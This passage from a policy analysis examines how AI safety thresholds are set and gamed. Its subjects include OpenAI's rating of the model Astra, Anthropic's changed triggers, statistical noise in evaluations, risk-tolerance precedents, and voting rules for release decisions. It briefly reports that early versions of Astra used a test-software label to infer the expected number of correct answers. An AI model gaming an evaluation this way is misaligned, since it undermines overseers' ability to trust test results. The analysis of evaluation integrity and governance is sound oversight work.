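OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave no hints. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

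The outside evidence was less clear. OpenAI also reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the trigger. After delaying parts of its development, OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

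Because the trigger was defined in words, OpenAI could use evidence that no single score could have captured, but it could also have reached the opposite conclusion. Its decision on 7 August to act once it could no longer rule out the Critical level limited this danger, because it made the weeks of uncertainty a reason for safeguards.

### Numbers that companies dropped

Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, testers were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a dangerous level, so that a warning would come well before a model reached that level. Anthropic removed the number in October 2024, along with a rule that testers should spend 1 per cent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. It said the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be.

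Anthropic's running record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also includes an admission from that time that the company's tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The buffer failed because nobody knew how to measure models against it. Anthropic was not trying to avoid a threshold that a model had just crossed, since it believed its models were still below the levels that required stronger safeguards.

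Anthropic changed the policy's trigger for automated research when its models were much closer to crossing it. In March 2025 it set a lower level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling the level out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no trigger for entry-level work. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, the company explained that models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they seemed close to a threshold but nobody could establish whether they had crossed it.

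The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the trigger to avoid crossing it. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to the one the old trigger would have required. But a developer that removes a trigger just as it becomes hard to rule out that a model has crossed it loses the benefit of committing in advance. Anthropic has since changed the definition twice more. In April it clarified that doubling referred to AI progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both changes make the trigger clearer, and the July one also excludes a case that readers might have thought the trigger covered.

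OpenAI has kept the wording of its levels while replacing the tests it uses to assess them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI reduced the levels to two, High and Critical, in April 2025. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High level for cyber attacks as vague at the time. It also warned that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before reaching that level, which requires models to automate attacks.

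By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both of the automated tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity, because models had saturated them. No model lost its safeguards as a result, since Astra had moved up to Critical. OpenAI also retired two biology tests for Critical. Astra was far below the cutoff on both, and on one it scored zero against a cutoff of 30 per cent. OpenAI had noticed that some unfinished versions of Astra could use a label in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Replacing a faulty test is good practice, and it is easiest to defend when, as here, no model is close to the cutoff.

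### How chance and set-up move a score

A score comes from a limited number of tasks, so part of it is luck. Suppose a policy requires safeguards at a score of 50 per cent and the test has 20 tasks, the size of OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench. A model that would succeed on 55 per cent of all such tasks should trigger the safeguards. On average it will complete 11 of the 20, but it falls below the cutoff whenever it completes nine or fewer. The chance of that is the sum of the chances of each result from zero to nine:

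P(9 or fewer) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(20−k), for k = 0 to 9 ≈ 0.25

Here k is the number of successes, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 20. The model's score therefore fails to trigger the safeguards about 25 per cent of the time, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

Testers also have to choose a set-up, which includes the instructions, the software tools and the time allowed. If three set-ups are equally defensible and each independently has a 75 per cent chance of reaching the cutoff, the chance that at least one falls below it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. A tester who wanted a low score could run all three, report the lowest and describe the method truthfully.

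In practice the set-ups would share the same tasks, so their results would tend to rise and fall together. The true figure would then usually lie somewhere between 25 and 58 per cent. Adding tasks reduces both chances:

| Number of tasks | Chance that one set-up scores below 50% | Chance that at least one of three does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 58% |
| 100 | 13% | 35% |
| 400 | 2% | 6% |

These figures assume a true success rate of 55 per cent and independent results. A policy can also reverse the tester's advantage by counting the highest of the three scores. With 20 tasks, the model would then avoid triggering safeguards only if all three scores were below the cutoff, which happens less than 2 per cent of the time. However, this rule also produces more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent, which should not trigger safeguards, would reach the cutoff about 41 per cent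 of the time with one set-up and 79 per cent with the highest of three.

Another remedy is to act at a lower score than the one that causes concern. If the worrying success rate is 50 per cent and the test has 20 tasks, a developer that acts at seven successes, or 35 per cent, would miss a model at the worrying rate about 6 per cent of the time. But a model with a true rate of only 30 per cent would also trigger safeguards about 39 per cent of the time. With 100 tasks, the developer could act at 42 per cent, miss a model at the worrying rate about 4 per cent of the time, and almost never trigger safeguards for one at 30 per cent. A larger test allows a smaller margin. Neither margin covers abilities that every set-up fails to bring out, so the developer has to add a further allowance for those.

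The rule for counting successes can affect a test result more than chance does. In Irregular's tests of long cyber operations, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. It would therefore pass a 75 per cent cutoff only if a challenge counted as solved after a single success. For many kinds of misuse, that rule better reflects the risk, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

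The same uncertainty affects Astra's rating for AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78 per cent), which OpenAI judged to be below its indicative threshold for High. If the bugs are a fair sample of such work, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 63 to 88 per cent. If the cutoff were anywhere in that range, this test alone could not settle whether Astra falls below it. A policy that states the number of tasks, the set-up and the counting rule before testing begins leaves less room to choose a convenient answer.

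### The classified federal benchmark

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government chooses the test and the score. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had until 1 August 2026 to develop the classified cyber benchmark. The NSA director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, before setting the cutoff. The order gives no number for the cutoff and does not describe the harm or level of ability the director should base it on.

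A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they do not have to. If the model qualifies, the developer can offer the government early access and help it choose trusted partners who will use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. These provisions are voluntary, and the order rules out using them to create a licensing requirement, so a developer risks less by scoring above the federal cutoff than it would if the result could block a release.

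The public evidence on Astra does not show whether the government has used the cutoff. On 7 August, six days after the deadline for the benchmark, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model, but did not say whether it would do so under the order. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it applied its own definition and did not mention a federal designation.

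Keeping the tasks classified keeps them out of training data, which avoids the weakness OpenAI found in ExploitBench, and may make the cutoff harder to aim below. But outsiders then cannot check how many tasks the test has, how the agencies count refusals and repeated attempts, or how often a model near the cutoff would land on the wrong side by chance.

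## Choosing a tolerable level of risk or harm

Every capability trigger implies a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, even if nobody has written it down. A risk threshold makes that judgment explicit by pairing a likelihood with a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose new model adds 0.01 per cent to the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. By releasing the model, the company accepts that risk whether or not it has calculated the figure. Regulators in other industries have set such numbers for decades, some with much better justification than others.

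### One in a million

A well-known risk cutoff began as a working assumption. Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, the US government found traces of a cancer-causing herbicide in cranberries and advised people not to buy them, which nearly ruined the growers. Officials then asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which doses of such substances were safe. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan published a method for designing the animal tests. They needed a definition of "safe", so they assumed it meant a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer. When Mantel was later asked how he had chosen the figure, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat", according to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991).

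The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the same figure in 1973 for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. Its final rule, in 1977, relaxed the figure to one in a million. The FDA had asked for public comment on the level and received two replies. It called a one-in-a-million risk "essentially zero", meaning that officials would not look into anything smaller, and stated that the figure did not define an acceptable level of residues.

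Other agencies later used it as exactly that, most expensively as a target for cleaning up hazardous waste. Kelly compares this to setting a highway speed limit of 1 mile per hour because instruments cannot tell a car moving at that speed from a parked one. It makes sense to ignore speeds below 1, but not to make 1 the limit. Kelly's team telephoned the agencies that used the number, and no official could explain where it came from. A review of 132 federal decisions found that regulators in practice tolerated a higher risk, about 1 in 10,000.

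What the number measures also changed as it spread. The FDA's one in a million is the chance of developing cancer over a lifetime of exposure, or about 1 in 70 million a year over 70 years. Many safety regulators now use one in a million as a yearly risk of death, which permits about 70 times as much risk. The gap is wider still if only fatal cancers are counted.

### Accident records, everyday risks and costs

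Aviation's number has a firmer basis. US guidance from 1988 limits any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them. The figure of 100 was a guess, but regulators can check the total rate against later accident statistics.

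The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based the safety goals it developed in the 1980s on everyday risks. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. The commission also compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative, and consulted the public. It uses the goals to decide whether to impose new safety requirements on all plants.

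In the nuclear industry, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. When the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed this approach, it looked at the risks people accept in activities such as driving. Regulators have since extended the approach to other major industrial hazards, though not always with the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

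Comparing the risk of an AI-assisted attack with the risk of driving would make the attack risk look more acceptable than it is, because most victims would never have chosen it. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

A regulator can also weigh the cost of preventing harm. Gibson's *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* describes how the chemical company ICI could convert a possible accident into a yearly cost and compare it with the yearly cost of prevention. The same method works for deaths if a regulator puts a value on preventing one. Suppose the value is $10 million and a safeguard cuts the yearly risk of death for each of a million people from 10 in a million to one in a million. The safeguard prevents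 nine deaths a year on average, so it is worth up to $90 million a year.

Few regulators have chosen a tolerable level of risk systematically. Most copied numbers from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Copying has produced some agreement on the risk to one person, but hardly any on accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require 1 in 100 billion.

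| Ground for the number | Example | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past accidents | One in a billion flight hours | No record of AI catastrophes to work from |
| Comparison with accepted risks | US nuclear safety goals | Most of those at risk have not chosen it, and no other industry offers similar benefits |
| Cost of preventing harm | Risk-to-benefit ratio in shipping | Company revenue, which shipping regulators used to measure benefit, leaves out gains such as scientific advances |
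| What is achievable | "As low as reasonably practicable" | Little agreement on which safeguards work or what they should cost |
| Convention | One in a million | People copy the number without its unit or purpose |

### What carries over to AI

The usual limit on risk to one person works poorly for AI, because AI could expose almost everyone to a small chance of the same disaster. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

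The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, that is a risk of about 1 in 7 million each, well below the one-in-a-million limit. But under British rules on dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The increase the specialists forecast is 120 times that chance, for an event at least 100 times as deadly. Their forecasts are opinions that can't be checked against any accident record, but even if they were 100 times too high, the risk would still exceed the British limit. A threshold for AI therefore has to cover the chance of many deaths at once.

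Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide what it covers and over what period. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for each model would allow a total of about 30 in 10,000 once 30 models exist. Similarly, American rocket-launch rules once allowed 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three. A 12-month period suits a company's planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so much of the harm could fall outside it.

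For dangers that already exist, such as cyber attacks, Koessler and colleagues would limit how much AI increases the risk, measured in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is harder to define, because if each developer compares its model with a world that already contains its rivals' models, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

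### From a tolerable probability to a test score

To turn a risk threshold into a capability trigger, a regulator first states the tolerable risk, then models how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally works backwards to the ability at which the risk becomes too high. For a biological attack, a very simple model is:

added yearly probability = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of making the weapon × chance that the weapon kills more than 1,000 people

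Suppose the regulator borrows the British limit and tolerates an added yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. It estimates that two groups a year try to get a model's help, that 1 per cent get past the safeguards, and that 10 per cent of working weapons would kill more than 1,000 people. The largest tolerable increase in a group's chance of success is then:

0.0001 ÷ (2 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

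The regulator still needs a test score. Suppose laboratory trials show that a model scoring 30 per cent on a written test adds 2 percentage points to novices' success rate, and a model scoring 50 per cent adds 8. On a straight line between those results, an increase of 5 points corresponds to a score of 40 per cent, which becomes the trigger.

Nobody knows the number of attempts well. A tenfold error in that one input changes the answer as follows:

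| Attempts per year | Largest tolerable increase in success | Trigger on the written test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 50 percentage points | None, since even a perfect score adds only 23 points |
| 2 | 5 percentage points | 40% |
| 20 | 0.5 percentage points | 25% |

The error also affects how much evidence the regulator needs. If 1 per cent of novices succeed without help, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point increase needs roughly 210 people in each group. Detecting a half-point increase would take about 7,700 in each group. At 20 attempts a year, it would be easier to improve the safeguards. If only 0.1 per cent of attempts got past them, the trigger could stay at 40 per cent.

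Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many people want to cause mass harm. Without both kinds of information, a company tends to ask whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but not how likely that is. Koessler and colleagues found this to be the usual practice in 2024. OpenAI's cutoff of 31 per cent on its virology test, for example, comes from experts' scores and does not correspond to any stated probability of harm.

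### The harm figures in American state laws

State legislators have specified a size of harm, but not a probability, to define the disasters that developers must assess and report.

| Bill or law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
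| California SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047 used a dollar cutoff from early on. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a draft that set it at $500 million for attacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by autonomous models, and Fortune (2024) reported the same amount when the Assembly passed the bill. A cutoff for the number of people harmed first appeared in the 2025 bills. In July it was more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and by 5 September it was more than 50.

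The committee's September analysis says the bill covers weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control because earlier technologies, such as search engines, did not pose these dangers to the same degree. It gives no reason for the cutoffs of 50 people or $1 billion. It lists many amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but not the change from 100 people to 50, which widened it.

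Other changes to the definition may matter more than the number. The July version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only a single incident. If an AI system carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion. The July wording would probably have covered the thefts as a scheme, but a developer could now argue that no single incident came close to $1 billion. The final law also excludes losses in share value.

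The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the figure at 100 or more, and a wholesale rewrite of the bill lowered it to 50. Governor Hochul had opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The findings in the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cover catastrophic risk in general and give no justification for either figure. Illinois reused the template, and CNHI, a news company, reports that industry lobbyists had pressed for a common standard. New York and Illinois therefore appear to have adopted 50 because California had.

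Together, the two figures imply a value of $20 million per person, or $10 million under the earlier limit of 100. US federal agencies value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the figures are at least plausible in size. That may be a coincidence, especially since the laws count serious injuries along with deaths.

The larger gap is that none of the three laws sets a probability threshold. They cover risks that are "foreseeable and material", and a developer could reasonably call a 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths either material or immaterial. New York's original bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act does not. A developer that identifies a catastrophic risk must now describe how it handles the risk but may still release the model.

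### Scores made from ranks

Organisations that cannot estimate probabilities often rank risks instead. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and many users multiply the two ranks to get a single score. Suppose a developer uses these five ranks:

| Rank | Yearly probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
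| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | Above 1 in 10 | Above 10,000 |

For example, a cyber attack on hospitals might have a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and kill 500 people. Multiplying its likelihood score by its severity score gives 3 × 3 = 9, and its expected toll is 2.5 deaths a year. An engineered epidemic might have a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year and kill a million people. It scores only 1 × 5 = 5, but its expected toll is 50 deaths a year. A developer who ranks risks by score would deal with the cyber attack first, although the epidemic's expected toll is 20 times higher.

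Multiplying the ranks causes part of the error, because ranks show order but not distance. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates this with fuel leaks that a matrix puts in the wrong order. Here each rank stands for a tenfold step, so adding the ranks would be more accurate, but both hazards would still score 6. The rest of the error comes from the top severity rank, which treats 10,001 deaths the same as a million.

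*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard critique. Cox observed that national and international standards had encouraged the use of risk matrices, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He showed that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small share of pairs of hazards, and that its ratings can be worse than random if the likelier hazards tend to be less severe. AI risks fit that pattern, since developers worry about both frequent minor misuse and very rare catastrophes.

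Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts many of these limits but defends matrices as a way to structure a meeting, because they present complicated information concisely and prompt discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. These benefits are a good reason to use a matrix in a workshop, but not to write its score into a rule. A developer that can estimate a probability and a death toll well enough to rank them can instead multiply the estimates and show the range of uncertainty.

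### Whether a stated number disciplines judgment

A company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold fixed beforehand removes that option. A threshold stated in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without a common unit, it could set its cyber trigger at a much higher level of risk than its biology trigger without noticing. Because the threshold limits harm without prescribing safeguards, developers can look for cheaper ways to meet it.

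The objection is that the threshold still depends on judgment, because someone has to estimate the risk. In the biological example, an analyst who assumes one attempt every five years gets no trigger, while one who assumes 20 attempts a year gets a strict one, and neither has said anything false. Companies could use that freedom to produce low estimates. A precise threshold can also make a weak guess look scientific, and the history of the one-in-a-million threshold shows that officials can apply a number for a long time without knowing what it meant.

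Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability triggers, but basing decisions mainly on those triggers until risk estimates improve. Crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically blocking a release. They also suggest asking different assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the final figure toward a convenient answer.

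This is a sensible division for AI at present, provided that developers publish the inputs. Critics can challenge a figure such as "two attempts a year" with evidence, but the phrase "foreseeable and material" gives them nothing specific to dispute. Whoever sets the threshold should also state which end of the uncertainty range it uses. If the range is 0.2 to 20 attempts a year and the rule uses the upper end, the trigger is 25 per cent, and a developer that wants a higher trigger must produce evidence that attempts are rarer.

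## Choosing how many people must approve

Even when a policy sets the tolerable risk at 1 in 10,000, somebody has to decide whether a given model exceeds it. Executive Order 14409 leaves the cutoff on its cyber benchmark to one official, the NSA director. Companies and governments often use a group instead, and must then choose how many members have to agree.

A quorum sets only how many members must take part. Approval can require a simple majority (more than half), a supermajority (a larger share, such as two-thirds), or unanimity. A veto lets one person or body block a decision however the others vote. The rule must also specify who counts toward the total. On a nine-member board with a quorum of five, a 3–2 vote passes if the rule counts only those present, but fails if it requires a majority of all nine members, which is five votes.

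### What each extra vote buys

Suppose five reviewers decide whether a developer may release a model. Each judges independently and is wrong 20 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. Under majority rule, an unsafe model gets through if at least three reviewers make a mistake:

P(3 or more wrong) = Σ C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5−k), for k = 3 to 5 ≈ 0.058

If all five people must approve, an unsafe model passes only if all five are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.03 per cent (0.2^5). But a safe model passes only 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5), because all five must be right.

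| Votes needed | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that a safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to block a safe one. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. Out of 1,000 models, requiring four votes instead of three stops about five more unsafe releases and blocks 184 more safe models. The fourth vote is worth requiring if releasing an unsafe model does more than 36 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Requiring a fifth vote stops less than one further unsafe release and blocks another 369 safe models, so the ratio must exceed 576. A developer might think the ratio is that high for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not for a routine update.

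### When reviewers share a briefing

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. According to the theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five reviewers is right 94 per cent of the time, and among 11 about 99 per cent.

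Most of this benefit depends on the reviewers judging independently. If all five follow the same briefing, and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they approve 20 per cent of unsafe models under any of the three rules.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the briefing misleads everyone 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise each reviewer errs independently about 11 per cent of the time. Each reviewer is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. A majority then approves 11 per cent of unsafe models, and unanimity approves 10 per cent, over 300 times the rate for independent reviewers. Unanimity also blocks half of the safe models. Requiring agreement between two reviewers who work from separate evidence would be better on both counts, approving 4 per cent of unsafe models and 64 per cent of safe ones.

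### The voting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, so only one person must approve. But under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the company's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the commercial company's directors.

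When a group votes on whether to halt a release, requiring more votes makes the check weaker. If all five independent reviewers had to agree to stop a release, they would stop only 33 per cent of unsafe ones. Independence also matters, because the committee can catch the chief executive's mistakes only if it has evidence beyond the internal assessment that the chief executive relied on. Many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

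Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust votes on the company's directors but not on its models. The Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and the sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote. One seat was vacant in late October 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he saw no explicit requirement for decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

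Shareholders elect the other three directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote, just enough to outvote everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Four founders who agree can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. The arrangement ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

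Under the Trust's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, while Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch". Anthropic planned for the required supermajority to rise as the Trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher. The announcement gave no figures, so it did not explain the choice of any particular threshold. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) adds that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions.

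The public offering changed who holds power over the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. If so, those who can overrule the trustees include the executives whom the Trust's directors are meant to oversee.

### The EU's voting rules

The AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Commission. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Such an alert is one way the Commission can learn of a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

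The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 panel members in June. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a request for information from a developer needs the support of one-third of the members, or 20. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31, because, according to the regulation, it could have serious implications for the developer.

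That reason supports requiring more approvals for an alert than for an information request, but it doesn't support 31 in particular. An alert imposes no duties by itself, because the AI Office decides whether to act on it or close it. A false alarm therefore does little harm compared with a missed danger, which favors a lower number.

The threshold also stays at 31 however many members vote, so not responding has the same effect as voting no. Suppose a model is dangerous and each expert who votes has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If all 60 vote, an alert is almost certain. If 40 vote, the chance falls to 73 per cent, and if 35 vote, to 14 per cent.

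The experts' judgments may not be independent either. When the panel obtains a developer's confidential documents, only the member leading the task and the contributors (normally two) may see them. This protects trade secrets, but the other 57 members would have to rely on what those three told them, which recreates the problem of the shared briefing.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, but the Council, which represents EU governments, and the European Parliament can each block it. Under the EU treaties, the Council needs objections from at least 72 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. With 27 members, that means at least 20 governments. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. The AI Act gives both bodies three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

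The required majorities apply to delegated acts in every field, so nobody chose them with AI in mind. They make it hard for governments to stop the Commission from changing the threshold. France and Germany, which wanted a higher threshold in 2025, have about a third of the EU's population. With Spain's support, they could keep the Council from blocking an increase.

### Winning close votes

Shareholder voting provides the best evidence that people manipulate votes near a threshold, the equivalent of bunching in money or compute. If management had no influence over the count, its proposals would narrowly pass about as often as they narrowly failed. Listokin found in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* that management's proposals were overwhelmingly more likely to pass narrowly than to fail narrowly.

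The 2008 published version of *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* concludes that management gets very accurate information about the likely result and then acts to change it, probably near the time the polls close. Management can spend company money on campaigning, and it may also influence which votes count and when voting ends. Persuading shareholders is lawful, and bunching cannot show which of these methods management used.

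*Management (of) Proposals* (Babenko, Choi and Sen, 2022) estimates that managers change the outcome of about 65 per cent of their proposals that are heading for a narrow defeat. Their methods include adjourning the meeting, which gives them time to find more votes, and campaigning selectively among shareholders. The pattern is stronger at companies where large institutions own few of the shares, and when ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, recommends voting against the proposal.

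A safety committee takes too few votes for anyone to detect bunching in its record, but its chair could use the same methods more easily. The chair of a five-member committee could spend an afternoon asking the other four how they intend to vote and, if expecting to lose 3–2, postpone the meeting until an opponent is away.

Whoever controls the agenda can also resubmit a proposal that was rejected. If the five independent reviewers decide by majority and judge each submission afresh, an unsafe model has a 5.8 per cent chance of passing each time, and about a 26 per cent chance of passing at least once in five submissions. Whoever controls the agenda can also bundle an unpopular change with a popular one. Governments cannot amend a delegated act, so the Commission could combine a higher compute threshold with new benchmarks that most of them want, and they would have to accept or reject both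 together.

### Boycotts and vacancies

A turnout quorum can let opponents defeat a change by not voting. Suppose a referendum counts only if at least half of the electorate votes, and 35 per cent of the electorate support a change while 25 per cent oppose it. The change passes if everyone with a view votes, because turnout is 60 per cent, but it fails if the opponents stay at home, because turnout falls to 35 per cent.

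Opponents have used this method in Italy, where a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part. Before a 2005 vote on loosening restrictions on fertility treatment, Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the Italian bishops' conference, urged people to abstain. Large majorities of those who voted supported the changes, but turnout was only about 26 per cent, so the law stayed in force. Some nonvoters were probably uninterested rather than boycotting, but it is impossible to tell how many from the result.

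*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) examined every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that were then EU members and found that turnout quorums increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums might differ from those without them in other ways, but *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) also found that quorums reduced participation, and that they made supporters of the status quo much more likely to boycott a vote.

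A boycott can also fail if supporters reach the quorum by themselves, because the opponents have then given up their chance to vote the change down. A theoretical model in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) shows that quorums can work against the status quo as well as for it. Quorums can also compromise the secret ballot, because when one side stays home, anyone seen voting is probably on the other side.

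The same incentive to stay away can arise on a board. Suppose a nine-member board needs five members present and four votes in favour, and four members want to release a model. The release passes if even one of the five opponents attends, but fails if all five stay away. Requiring five votes in favour, however many members attend, removes this incentive because an absence then has the same effect as a vote against.

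Changing who sits on a board can matter more than changing any member's vote. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the removal. The episode still showed that a board majority can make a decision without being able to keep it in place.

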